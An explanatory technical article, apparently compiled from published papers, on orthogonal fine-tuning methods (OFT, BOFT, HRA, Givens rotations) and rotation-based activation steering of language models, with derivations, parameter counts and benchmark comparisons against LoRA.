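# Orthogonal transformations in the fine-tuning and activation steering of language models

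## Background: weights, activations and orthogonal matrices

An orthogonal transformation rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, much as turning a sheet of paper on a desk changes the direction a drawing faces without stretching it. Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) multiplies a trained language model's weight matrices by orthogonal matrices learned from new examples. Rotation steering leaves the weights unchanged and rotates the vectors that the model computes while it runs. Both methods change how the model behaves, and researchers hope that preserving lengths and angles will limit the harm to its other abilities.

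A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) by passing vectors through a long series of matrices. The entries of the matrices are the weights, which stay the same for every prompt once training has set them. The vectors are the activations, and the model computes new ones for every token.

### Inside a transformer block

Today's large language models are mostly transformers, stacks of near-identical blocks. For each token the model carries one running vector, the residual stream, with thousands of coordinates (4,096 in Llama-3-8B). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as nothing more than a sum: the token's starting vector plus the output of every layer so far. A block adds to the sum twice, once from its attention part and once from its multilayer perceptron (MLP):

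```
h_mid = h     + Attention(Norm(h))
h_out = h_mid + MLP(Norm(h_mid))
```

Normalisation comes before each part, hence the name "pre-norm". *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025), a paper on rotation steering, describes Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 as following this pattern, though Gemma 2 also normalises after each part.

The normaliser in these models is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute for the older LayerNorm. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain:

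```
RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h),   RMS(h) = sqrt((h_1² + ... + h_d²) / d)
```

The sign ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and every gain is 1 at the start of training. With all gains at 1, the vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13), because the normalization removes differences in length and keeps the direction. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean; Zhang and Sennrich dropped that step and got comparable results with 7% to 64% less running time.

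Rotating a vector does not change its length, so rotating it before or after dividing by its root mean square gives the same result. The gain breaks this equivalence because it scales coordinates individually, while a rotation mixes them. *QuaRot*, a method for compressing models (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024), avoids the problem by multiplying the gains into the next weight matrix beforehand, so that the normaliser only divides.

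The normalised vector x goes into attention, which moves information between tokens. Each of several attention "heads" computes a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x for every token. For each token, the head takes the dot products of its query with its own key and those of earlier tokens. The softmax function converts these dot products into positive coefficients that sum to one, and the head uses them to compute a weighted sum of the corresponding values. An output matrix W_O maps this sum back to the size of the stream. Many models also rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so rotations are already part of ordinary transformers. The MLP works on each token separately. In the common gated form it computes W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function.

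W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_gate and W_up take their input from the residual stream through the normaliser, so we call them reader matrices. W_O and W_down produce what the block adds to the stream, so we call them writer matrices. The embedding at the bottom of the stack also writes to the stream, and the unembedding at the top, which turns the final vector into scores for the next token, also reads from it.

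Elhage and colleagues point out that one can therefore rotate the whole stream without changing the model's behaviour, provided every matrix that touches the stream rotates to match. Each matrix W that writes to the stream becomes RW, each matrix W that reads from it becomes WR^T, and the two rotations cancel. QuaRot uses such a rotation to spread out a few abnormally large coordinates, which makes the numbers easier to store in 4 bits. The compressed Llama 2 70B keeps 99% of its performance on tasks given without examples. Any loss comes from rounding, since the rotation alone leaves the output unchanged. OFT and rotation steering change behaviour because they rotate weights or activations in one place without the matching rotation elsewhere.

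Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that some coordinates of the stream are special in trained models, although by this argument none should be. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the updates to each coordinate separately. The cancellation still holds in these models because it follows from algebra alone.

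### Changing the weights or changing the activations

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Full fine-tuning continues training on new data and may change all of them, so the developer has to store a second complete copy of the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) greatly reduced this storage. The method freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one, so that the layer computes y = Wx + BAx. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this reduced the data stored for each adapted version from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred adapted versions take about 354 GB, including the original model, compared with 35 TB for full copies. After training, the developer can store W + BA as a single matrix, so the model runs at its original speed. OFT also freezes W, but multiplies it by a learned matrix instead of adding one to it.

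Activation steering changes a model's activations as it runs, without changing its weights. The two standard edits both use a direction d, a vector of length 1 associated with some behaviour, such as refusing a request. Vector addition replaces an activation h by h + a d, where the number a sets the strength. Direction removal replaces h by h - d d^T h, which subtracts the part of h along d. Researchers commonly find d by running the model on two contrasting sets of prompts (such as harmful and harmless requests), averaging the activations for each set, and taking the difference between the two averages.

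Both edits usually change the length of h as well as its direction. The right value of a is hard to choose because activations tend to grow longer from layer to layer, so a value that overwhelms an early activation may barely change a late one. Vu and Nguyen take this as a reason to rotate instead. They add that only direction matters, because RMSNorm removes the length. This is right for the input to the next attention or MLP sublayer, but it is less clear for later layers. Later blocks add their outputs to the edited stream, and those outputs change the direction of a longer vector less.

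One reason to move an edit from the activations into the weights is that it makes the model easier to serve. Fast inference software is built to run the same fixed sequence of operations every time, and Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steer2Edit* that editing activations partway through disrupts this sequence. Folding the edit into the weights avoids the problem. Zhu and Khalili (2026) stress in *WAQS* that the result is an ordinary model file, which needs no special code and adds no work at runtime. Anyone who loads the file gets the edited behaviour.

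In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) recommend changing weights when the new behaviour should be global and lasting, and steering when it should be temporary or depend on context, since an operator can turn steering up, down or off immediately. They base their comparison on other people's results and call their ratings indicative. Merging a LoRA correction into W also reduces flexibility, because it becomes awkward to serve several differently adapted versions in one batch.

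Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) therefore go in the opposite direction in *First-Order Steering*. They derive steering vectors from LoRA corrections so that they can adjust the strength of each behaviour and combine several behaviours by addition. The translation is an approximation, and for a given prompt their bound on its error grows with the square of the strength, so it is safest for weak steering.

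### Orthogonal matrices

A square matrix R is orthogonal if R^T R = I, where R^T is the transpose (rows and columns exchanged) and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The inverse of R is therefore R^T. For any vectors u and v, the dot product of Ru and Rv is u^T R^T R v, which equals u^T v, so R preserves dot products. It therefore also preserves lengths and angles, which are functions of dot products.

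The determinant of an orthogonal matrix R is +1 if R is a rotation and -1 if R includes a reflection. Papers on language models often call both kinds rotations. For example, QuaRot uses the term "rotation" throughout, but the smallest of the matrices it builds on, the 2 by 2 Hadamard matrix, has determinant -1 and is a reflection.

In two dimensions, a rotation by the angle θ is

```
R(θ) = [ cos θ   -sin θ ]
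       [ sin θ    cos θ ]
```

In a space of thousands of dimensions, the simplest rotation does the same thing inside one plane. Take two perpendicular vectors of length 1, b and c, that span the plane. The rotation sends b to (cos θ) b + (sin θ) c and c to (cos θ) c - (sin θ) b, and it leaves everything perpendicular to the plane where it was. As a matrix:

```
R = I + (cos θ - 1)(b b^T + c c^T) + (sin θ)(c b^T - b c^T)
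```

Any rotation is a combination of turns in mutually perpendicular planes, each turn having its own angle. Specifying an arbitrary rotation in d dimensions takes d(d - 1)/2 numbers, about 8.4 million when d is 4,096.

The simplest reflection is I - 2 d d^T, where d is a unit vector. It reverses the component of a vector along d. Direction removal has almost the same formula, I - d d^T, but is not orthogonal. It subtracts the component once instead of twice, which sets it to zero, and no later step can recover it.

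### Singular values, and an example

Weight matrices are seldom orthogonal. They stretch some directions and shrink others, and the singular value decomposition separates this scaling from rotation and reflection. It writes any matrix as W = U S V^T, where U and V are orthogonal and S is zero except for non-negative numbers on its diagonal, which are called the singular values, or spectrum, of W. The layer y = Wx first rotates or reflects its input by V^T, then scales it along the coordinate axes by the singular values, and then rotates or reflects it by U.

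Multiplying W by an orthogonal matrix R on either side does not change its singular values. If W = U S V^T is a singular value decomposition, then multiplying on the output side gives RW = (RU) S V^T, and multiplying on the input side gives WR = U S (V^T R). A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so both expressions are singular value decompositions with the same S. Adding a LoRA correction BA to W generally does change the singular values.

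Multiplying W by an orthogonal matrix on the left affects its neurons differently than multiplying on the right. A neuron is one row of W, the vector of weights that produces one coordinate of the output. For example, W could be diag(2, 1), which doubles the first coordinate and keeps the second, and the orthogonal matrix could be a rotation by 30 degrees.

| Matrix | First neuron | Second neuron | Lengths | Angle between them | Singular values |
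|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 and 1 | 90° | 2 and 1 |
| WR, input side | (1.73, -1) | (0.5, 0.87) | 2 and 1 | 90° | 2 and 1 |
| RW, output side | (1.73, -0.5) | (1, 0.87) | 1.80 and 1.32 | about 57° | 2 and 1 |

Rotating on the input side turns both neurons together, so they keep their lengths and stay perpendicular. Rotating on the output side makes each new neuron a mixture of the old ones, and the angle between them drops to about 57 degrees. Output-side rotation does preserve the geometry of the outputs, so RWx has the same length as Wx for every input x. An argument based on the angles between neurons therefore applies only to input-side rotation, while one based on the spectrum applies to both. The two sides are swapped in papers that write the layer as W^T x.

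These two guarantees place few limits on what the layer computes. For example, applying a 90-degree rotation to the input of diag(2, 1) reduces the length of the output for (1, 0) from 2 to 1. The spectrum and the angle between the neurons are unchanged, but the layer now amplifies (0, 1) instead. In a real model, such a change could amplify the wrong feature.

One question is whether orthogonality explains capability preservation, the tendency of an adapted or steered model to keep its scores on tasks the change was not meant to affect. The cause might instead be something more ordinary, such as the small size of the change. A second question is when a runtime rotation can become a permanent part of the weights. This may be harder than adding BA to W, even though it seems to require only multiplying a fixed rotation into a neighbouring weight matrix. Some steering methods choose a new angle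 for each activation, and the residual stream carries every edit past the next matrix to all the later ones.

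## Fine-tuning by multiplying weights with orthogonal matrices

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced OFT for image generators in *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning*. They wanted to teach Stable Diffusion new tasks, such as drawing one particular cat or following a given face pose, without spoiling the pictures it could already make. The method can also be applied to language models, because it works on any linear layer and language models consist largely of linear layers.

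### The learned rotation

Take a layer y = Wx with d inputs. OFT freezes the pretrained matrix W and puts a d by d orthogonal matrix R between W and its input:

```
y = W R x
```

Training starts at R = I, so at the first step the model behaves exactly as it did before. Gradient descent then changes R and leaves W alone. As with LoRA, the developer can afterwards store the result, WR, as a single matrix. In the PEFT software library this takes one function call, according to Hugging Face's *OFT* documentation. (Qiu and colleagues write the layer as W^T x, so the product they print as RW is the input-side rotation WR here.)

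The difficulty is keeping R orthogonal. Gradient descent nudges each entry of a matrix separately, and almost any such nudge breaks the condition R^T R = I. OFT therefore trains a different matrix Q, which is skew-symmetric: Q^T = -Q, so the diagonal is zero and each entry below it is the negative of its mirror image above. The Cayley transform turns Q into R:

```
R = (I + Q)(I - Q)^-1
```

Every skew-symmetric Q gives an orthogonal R. Transposing swaps I + Q with I - Q, so R^T = (I + Q)^-1 (I - Q). These two matrices commute, so R^T R = I. The inverse of I - Q always exists. If (I - Q)v were zero for some nonzero vector v, then v would equal Qv, and v^T v would equal v^T Q v. But v^T Q v is zero for any skew-symmetric Q, while v^T v is positive. Gradient descent can therefore move Q freely among skew-symmetric matrices, and R stays orthogonal. Training starts at Q = 0, where R = I.

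The transform yields only rotations, never reflections. I - Q is the transpose of I + Q, and a matrix has the same determinant as its transpose, so the determinant of R is the ratio of two equal numbers, +1. A search that starts at the identity and changes R continuously would stay among the rotations even without this restriction, because the determinant cannot jump from +1 to -1. Qiu and colleagues found that the restriction did no harm in practice.

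In two dimensions Q has a single free number q, and the transform works out to

```
Q = [ 0  -q ]      R = 1/(1 + q²) · [ 1 - q²    -2q   ]
    [ q   0 ]                       [  2q     1 - q²  ]
```

This is the rotation by the angle θ for which q = tan(θ/2). With q = 0.5, R has rows (0.6, -0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), a rotation of about 53 degrees. Applied to the layer W = diag(2, 1), it gives neurons (1.2, -1.6) and (0.8, 0.6), which still have lengths 2 and 1 and are still perpendicular. A quarter-turn requires q = 1. A half-turn would require an infinite q, so the Cayley transform can approach a half-turn but never reach it. The same limit applies to rotation in any plane in higher dimensions.

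### Splitting the rotation into blocks

For a layer with 4,096 inputs, a full Q has 8,386,560 free numbers, half as many as a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has entries, and each training step would have to invert a matrix of that size. Qiu and colleagues avoid both costs by making R block-diagonal. They divide the d coordinates of the input into consecutive groups of b and give each group its own small rotation:

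```
R = diag(R_1, R_2, ..., R_(d/b)),   each R_i a b by b rotation
```

Each b by b block of R has b(b - 1)/2 free parameters and there are d/b blocks, so R has d(b - 1)/2 in total. With d = 4,096 and b = 32, the default block size in Hugging Face's library, that is 63,488. A rank-8 LoRA correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has nearly the same number, 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536.

The parameter counts of OFT and LoRA diverge when the matrix is not square, because OFT's count depends only on the number of inputs. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 14,336 outputs, OFT still needs 63,488 numbers, whereas rank-8 LoRA needs 147,456. If the inputs and outputs are swapped, OFT needs 222,208 and LoRA's count stays the same. Reported counts also vary with the software, because early versions of OFT stored a full b by b array for each block and computed Q from it, which roughly doubles the total.

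The two methods save parameters in different ways. LoRA's correction BA can affect every entry of W but has low rank. OFT changes W by W(R - I), which usually has full rank, but R can only mix coordinates in the same group. With groups of 32, for example, coordinate 1 can mix with coordinate 32 but not with coordinate 33.

The same 2023 paper introduces two variants. Constrained OFT keeps R within a set distance of the identity, which limits how far the neurons rotate. Re-scaled OFT also learns a positive multiplier for each neuron. The multipliers don't affect the angles between neurons, but they generally change the singular values of the weight matrix, which plain OFT preserves.

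### Hyperspherical energy

The original reason for choosing orthogonal matrices was a quantity that measures how the neurons of a layer spread out over a sphere. Write w_i for the i-th neuron and ŵ_i for the same vector scaled to length 1. The hyperspherical energy of the layer is

```
HE(W) = sum over all pairs i ≠ j of  1 / ‖ŵ_i - ŵ_j‖
```

Two neurons that point in nearly the same direction contribute a large term, so the energy is high when the neurons' directions are clustered and low when they are spread evenly. Earlier work had linked low energy to better generalisation in image classifiers. For fine-tuning, Qiu and colleagues hypothesised that a good fine-tuned model should have nearly the same energy as the pretrained one, whatever that energy was.

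OFT meets this condition exactly. Replacing W by WR replaces each neuron w_i, taken as a column vector, by R^T w_i. This preserves the neuron's length, so the unit vector ŵ_i becomes R^T ŵ_i. The difference between two unit vectors becomes R^T(ŵ_i - ŵ_j), which has the same length as before because R^T is also orthogonal. Every term of the sum is therefore unchanged, and so is the total. The argument requires all neurons to share one R on the input side. For example, the two neurons of diag(2, 1) have energy 2/√2, about 1.41. An input-side rotation does not change this, but the 30-degree output-side rotation in the earlier table raises it to about 2.10.

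The argument from this theorem to the protection of pretrained knowledge relies on a conjecture. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that the angles between neurons are crucial to what a network knows, and they offer two experiments in support. In one, they trained a small network to reproduce pictures of flowers and then let each neuron pass on only the angle between itself and its input, or only the magnitudes. The network recovered the pictures almost perfectly from the angles alone and recovered nothing from the magnitudes alone. This is good evidence that a neuron's direction matters, but the experiment does not test the angles between neurons, which are the ones OFT holds fixed. OFT freely changes the angles between neurons and their inputs.

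In the other experiment, they removed the orthogonality constraint from R, and the model could no longer produce a realistic image. This shows that an unconstrained multiplier works badly for fine-tuning Stable Diffusion in their set-up. It doesn't show that energy is the reason, because an unconstrained R can also stretch or flatten its input.

A more recent measurement suggests that energy explains little of any difference between LoRA and OFT, because LoRA hardly changes it either. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, fine-tuned two language models and an image generator with six methods, four of which were LoRA or relatives of it with no orthogonality constraint. In every model, the average change in energy across the adapted matrices was below 0.01%.

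### Other ways to build the matrix

Liu, Qiu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original OFT, soon criticised its division of coordinates into blocks in *Parameter-Efficient Orthogonal Finetuning via Butterfly Factorization* (2023). They argued that a coordinate's index carries no meaning, so there is no good reason to let coordinate 1 mix with coordinate 32 but not with coordinate 33. They wanted an R in which every output coordinate can depend on every input coordinate, with far fewer parameters than a full rotation needs.

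Their answer, BOFT, takes its wiring from the fast Fourier transform. With eight coordinates and blocks of size 2, a first matrix rotates the pairs (1,2), (3,4), (5,6) and (7,8). A second rotates (1,3), (2,4), (5,7) and (6,8), and a third rotates (1,5), (2,6), (3,7) and (4,8). After three rounds each coordinate has received something from all the others, and the product of the three matrices has no forced zeros. It uses 12 angles, where a full rotation in eight dimensions has 28. Each round is the block-diagonal matrix of OFT with the coordinates shuffled beforehand and unshuffled afterwards, as a compact formula in *Parameter-efficient neural computing with programmable photonic meshes* (2026) makes plain:

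```
R = product over j = 1..m of  P_j · diag(R_j,1, ..., R_j,d/b) · P_j^T
```

Here P_j is a fixed permutation, and the small blocks again come from the Cayley transform. Using m rounds on d coordinates with blocks of size b requires (b - 1)dm/2 trainable parameters, and a single round is ordinary OFT. For 4,096 coordinates and blocks of size 2, twelve rounds let every output coordinate depend on every input coordinate. This takes 24,576 parameters, fewer than half as many as a single round with blocks of size 32.

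Even without forced zeros, R is still far from arbitrary, because the scheme has only 24,576 free numbers and describing every orthogonal matrix of this size takes 8.4 million. Liu and colleagues prove that products of butterfly matrices can approximate every orthogonal matrix, but their construction multiplies d - 1 pairs of them, which would take about 200 million numbers for d = 4,096. They regard the restriction as useful because full fine-tuning, which can produce any weight matrix, often performs worse.

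Yuan, Liu and Xu (2024), in *Bridging The Gap between Low-rank and Orthogonal Adaptation via Householder Reflection Adaptation*, build R from reflections. Their method, HRA, learns r unit vectors u_1 to u_r and multiplies the corresponding reflections:

```
R = (I - 2 u_1 u_1^T)(I - 2 u_2 u_2^T) ... (I - 2 u_r u_r^T)
```

Two reflections in a row rotate the plane of their two vectors by twice the angle between them. If the vectors are equal, the reflections cancel, so a chain with an even number of reflections can start at the identity. The scheme needs no matrix inverse, and r reflections in d dimensions use rd numbers, or 65,536 for sixteen reflections in 4,096 dimensions.

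HRA is also a constrained form of LoRA. Its chain of reflections multiplies out to I + UΓU^T, where the columns of U are the vectors u_i and Γ is a small r by r matrix computed from them. The adapted layer is then W + (WUΓ)U^T, which adds a LoRA correction of rank at most r to W. In this correction, A is U^T and B is WUΓ, so W and U determine B.

A chain with a fixed number of reflections cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, although Yuan and colleagues state that d - 1 reflections can. Each reflection flips the sign of the determinant, so a chain of r reflections always has determinant (-1)^r. Rotations have determinant 1, so with d = 4,096, a chain of 4,095 reflections cannot represent any rotation, while a chain of 4,096 can represent every rotation but no other orthogonal matrix. Chains of practical length are more limited, since sixteen reflections can change only the part of a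 vector that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace and leave the perpendicular part as it was.

The most economical choice is the Givens rotation, which turns one pair of coordinates by one angle and leaves the others alone. In *Parameter Efficient Quasi-Orthogonal Fine-Tuning via Givens Rotation*, Ma, Chu and colleagues (2024) arrange d - 1 of them in rounds, with d/2 separate pairs in the first round, d/4 in the second and so on, so that 4,096 coordinates take 12 rounds and 4,095 angles. They claim that this matches the expressive power of all rotations, but their theorem shows only that d - 1 Givens rotations can carry any one vector to any other of the same length. A rotation also has to place all the remaining directions. In three dimensions, for example, two angles are enough to aim a camera at any point, but a third is needed to roll it about its line of sight. Ma and colleagues also offer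 a "quasi-orthogonal" version, which lets each pair stretch and skew a little but adds a penalty to discourage this, because they consider exact angle preservation too rigid for tasks that shift the meaning of concepts slightly.

A fifth option is to save parameters by making the skew-symmetric matrix Q low-rank. *LoCO* (2026) does this and chains several of the resulting rotations. R leaves unchanged any vector that Q maps to zero, so each rotation acts only in a small subspace, though that subspace can involve all the coordinates.

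| Construction of R | Learned numbers, d = 4,096 | Reachable set | Work on each input vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full Cayley matrix | 8,386,560 | Every rotation without a half-turn | One dense 4,096 by 4,096 product |
| Cayley blocks, b = 32 (OFT) | 63,488 | Rotations within groups of 32 coordinates | 128 small products |
| Butterfly, b = 2, 12 rounds (BOFT) | 24,576 | A thin subset that mixes all coordinates | 12 sparse products in sequence |
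| 16 reflections (HRA) | 65,536 | Rotations that act in at most 16 dimensions | 16 short steps in sequence |
| Givens rotations in 12 rounds | 4,095 | A thinner subset, enough to aim one vector anywhere | 12 sparse products in sequence |

In theory, all of these except the first need little computation. But graphics processors handle a few large dense products more efficiently than long sequences of small ones. Yuan and colleagues note that software often treats the butterfly matrices as dense, which loses the saving. In *Amortizing Exact Orthogonality*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) timed several methods in one pipeline with DeBERTaV3-base, a 184-million-parameter language model, on six tasks from the GLUE language-understanding benchmark. BOFT with two rounds took 1.58 times as long to train as LoRA. HRA with sixteen reflections took 2.06 times as long and used more than three times the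 memory, and it ran out of memory on Qwen3.5-9B. The latest version of block-diagonal OFT took 1.10 times as long as LoRA.

### Approximating the inverse

That latest version is OFTv2, from Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable*. It rotates each input vector instead of recomputing the product WR at every training step, and it replaces the matrix inverse in the Cayley transform by the first few terms of a series. When the norm of Q (the largest factor by which it stretches any vector) is below 1,

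```
(I - Q)^-1 = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + ...
```

which is the Neumann series, the matrix counterpart of the geometric series. Cutting it short avoids the inverse, which is slow and can be numerically unstable. It also means that R is only approximately orthogonal.

If the series stops at Q^(p-1), the result equals the exact rotation multiplied by I - Q^p. In the two-dimensional example with q = 0.5, stopping at Q² (p = 3) lengthens every vector by 0.8%, while stopping one term later (p = 4) shortens every vector by 6%. The longer series does worse here because the leading errors cancel only when p is odd.

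Zhao and colleagues found the same effect in practice. The reference implementation stops at Q³ by default, the worse of the two stopping points, so they measured the departure from orthogonality in 5,184 trained blocks. It varied by five orders of magnitude, but even the worst block changed lengths by only about 0.7%. The errors are small because the learned rotations are modest. On one of the tasks, the norm of Q reached 0.16, a turn of about 18 degrees. Stopping at Q² instead reduced the error, made training 3.6% faster and did not measurably change the average score (a difference of 0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.05). Hugging Face's library lets the user choose whether to use the series. Its documentation recommends the series for speed, warns that performance may suffer slightly, and suggests trying both options.

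### Task performance and cost against LoRA

Part of the evidence that OFT improves on LoRA comes from results like those in the 2025 paper. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. OFTv2 solved 34.65% of the 1,319 test problems and LoRA solved 33.81%, a difference of about eleven problems. OFTv2 trained 17.65 million parameters, compared with 39.98 million for LoRA, but took longer, at 15 minutes 10 seconds on eight H100 processors compared with 12 minutes 10 seconds. Each method ran at one learning rate, which was four times as high for OFTv2.

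In the same paper, the gaps are much larger for models compressed to 4 bits. On the competition problems of AMC23, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 52.5% after orthogonal fine-tuning and 30.0% after LoRA. But the model had scored 50.0% before any fine-tuning, so nearly all of the gap comes from LoRA making it worse. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training in the 4-bit version of LoRA. They may be right, but a poorly chosen setting could produce the same result, even though they tried four learning rates for each method.

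HRA's original results raise a similar doubt. Yuan and colleagues report 55.8% on GSM8K for Llama-2-7B with 32 reflections, against 50.2% for LoRA, 50.1% for OFT and 50.6% for BOFT. The three comparison figures are identical to those in the BOFT paper.

Li and colleagues set out to remove such doubts. They reviewed 64 papers that propose fine-tuning methods and found only seven that clearly chose the learning rate for both the new method and its main rival from at least three candidates, using separate validation data. Then they ran their own comparison with tuned learning rates, three training runs per setting and roughly equal parameter budgets. Each model trained on 20,000 mathematics examples from the MetaMath data set. These are the GSM8K scores at the largest budget, with standard deviations across runs:

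| Model | LoRA | OFT | HRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.65 ± 0.42 | 83.50 ± 0.27 | 83.22 ± 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.90 ± 0.12 | 71.75 ± 1.18 | 71.04 ± 0.20 |

OFT and LoRA score the same here, and HRA no longer leads by five points. With this much tuning, whether you add a small matrix or multiply by a rotation seems to make little difference to the score on the target task.

Zhao and colleagues, who used five runs per setting, found that OFTv2 scored higher than LoRA on the GLUE tasks, averaging 88.81 against 87.91. On eight tests of commonsense reasoning with a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, OFTv2 scored slightly lower, averaging 86.82 against 87.24, and took a quarter longer to train (174 minutes 50 seconds against 140 minutes).

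Zhao and colleagues attribute the extra time to constructing an orthogonal matrix at every step, and propose a method that seldom does so. It trains W(I + S) with a skew-symmetric S, where I + S is the Cayley series cut off after its first term. I + S stretches vectors by at most 0.5% as long as the norm of S stays below 0.1. When the norm reaches that limit, the method replaces I + S with the nearest orthogonal matrix, multiplies this into W, and starts again from S = 0. On Qwen3.5-9B it averaged 88.38 in 134 minutes 18 seconds, scoring higher than LoRA in less time, although Zhao and colleagues ran this comparison themselves. On the GLUE tasks, the method beat LoRA only with the occasional correction. It averaged 89.45 when it restored orthogonality once per pass through the data, and 87.77, just below LoRA, when it never did.

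## Rotating activations while the model runs

The main reason to rotate activations instead of adding a vector to them is that activations get longer from layer to layer, so adding the same vector has uneven effects. Vu and Nguyen found that activation length grew roughly exponentially in all six models they measured. Adding a steering vector of length 5 to a perpendicular activation of length 10 turns the activation by 27 degrees, but adding it to a perpendicular activation of length 100 turns that activation by only 3 degrees.

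Within one layer, activation lengths vary much less. Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, found this in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and argued that edits should preserve this consistency. Length also seems to carry little of the meaning. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), simple classifiers given only an activation's direction detect concepts about as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only its length do little better than chance.

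Adding too large a vector can make a model less accurate and less fluent, as Pham and Nguyen show with Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which adds a fixed vector to the outputs of selected attention heads. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. At its recommended strength, ITI changed whether Llama-2-7B-Chat chose the right answer on 8.6% of the test questions. At thirteen times that strength, the figure rose to 34.2%, with more changes from right to wrong (20.1%) than from wrong to right (14.2%). Fluency suffers at much lower strengths. At just over three times the recommended strength, Llama-3-8B's perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) rose from 12 to over 4,000.

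### Adding a vector and restoring the length

A simple repair is to add the vector and then rescale the sum to the original length. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) does this while steering Gemma 2 2B toward fear or sadness. The combined edit is a rotation. The activation h, the steering direction d and the sum h + a d all lie in one plane through the origin, and rescaling only moves the sum along its own line. The result therefore lies in the same plane and has the same length as h, so it is h turned through some angle. If h starts at an angle θ0 from d, Vu and Nguyen's derivation gives the new angle θ1:

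```
tan θ1 = |h| sin θ0 / (|h| cos θ0 + a)
```

A positive a turns h toward d but never past it. Direction removal followed by rescaling turns h to exactly 90 degrees from d.

Rescaling corrects the activations' lengths, but they still turn by different angles. The activation of length 10 turns by 27 degrees and the one of length 100 by 3 degrees, because the angle depends on the ratio of a to |h|. A steering method can avoid this by setting the angle directly, which requires choosing a plane, an angle and the activations to turn.

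### Householder pseudo-rotation

Pham and Nguyen learn the plane and the angle from examples of right and wrong answers. For each layer they train a linear probe, a vector w for which w^T h should be positive if the model is processing a right answer and negative if it is processing a wrong one. The probe has no constant term, so the boundary w^T h = 0 is a hyperplane through the origin. When the model runs, the method leaves activations on the right side of the hyperplane alone and reflects the others across it:

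```
h_ref = (I - 2 w w^T / (w^T w)) h
```

A small neural network then predicts an angle γ between 0 and 180 degrees. The method places the final activation in the plane of h and h_ref, at the angle γ from h:

```
h' = (sin γ / sin δ) h_ref + (sin(δ - γ) / sin δ) h
```

Here δ is the angle between h and h_ref. If γ equals δ, the result is the reflected vector. A smaller γ rotates h less, and a larger γ rotates it further. Pham and Nguyen train the network on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. The target for an activation from a wrong answer is the angle to its counterpart from the right answer, and the target for an activation from a right answer is zero.

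The reflection is only a convenient way to find the plane in which the activation turns, and γ alone sets how far it turns. Because h and h_ref differ only by a multiple of w, adding w would move h in the same plane. When Pham and Nguyen dropped the angle network and used h_ref itself, the gains disappeared. One likely reason is that a reflection turns an activation by twice its angle from the hyperplane, so an activation just over the boundary barely moves.

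They edited the five layers with the most accurate probes and tested on half of TruthfulQA. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy on multiple-choice questions with one right answer. The standard errors are 2.2 to 2.5 points.

| Model | Unedited | LoRA | ITI | Predicted vector, added | Reflection only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 29.6 | 29.1 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 30.1 | 51.8 |
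| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 36.4 | 38.6 | 39.9 | 29.3 | 35.9 | 52.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 54.3 | 54.8 | not tested | 50.6 | 53.8 | 55.0 |

The gains are large for the two Llama models and within the error for Mistral. The comparison with ITI favors rotation, because ITI shifts every activation by the same amount while the angle network adapts to each one. Adding a predicted vector is a fairer comparison because it also uses a trained network, and it did much worse. But that network has to learn to predict thousands of coordinates from a few hundred questions, while the angle network predicts one number, so the result does not show that rotation did better because it preserves length.

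The method also did little harm to fluency, raising Llama-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 13.71 to 13.72, but the model processed samples about 15% more slowly. Llama-2's score on a set of simple ethical questions rose from 22% to 61%. That set probably contains only 23 questions, since all the scores on it are multiples of 1/23.

### Angular Steering and its plane

Angular Steering, which Vu and Nguyen presented at NeurIPS 2025, requires no training and lets the user choose the rotation angle. It uses the same plane for every token and every layer.

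To steer between sadness and happiness, for example, an operator runs the model on two contrasting sets of texts and records the last token's activation after each normaliser, which gives two recording points per block. At each point, the difference between the two sets' average activations is a candidate direction for the emotion. The candidate most similar on average to all the others, scaled to length 1, becomes the first axis of the plane, b. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the candidates vary most. The part of that direction perpendicular to b, scaled to length 1, becomes the second axis, c. Vu and Nguyen reason that the candidates are imperfect estimates of a single feature, so a plane built from them should contain little besides that feature. They acknowledge that this is a heuristic and may not suit every behaviour or model.

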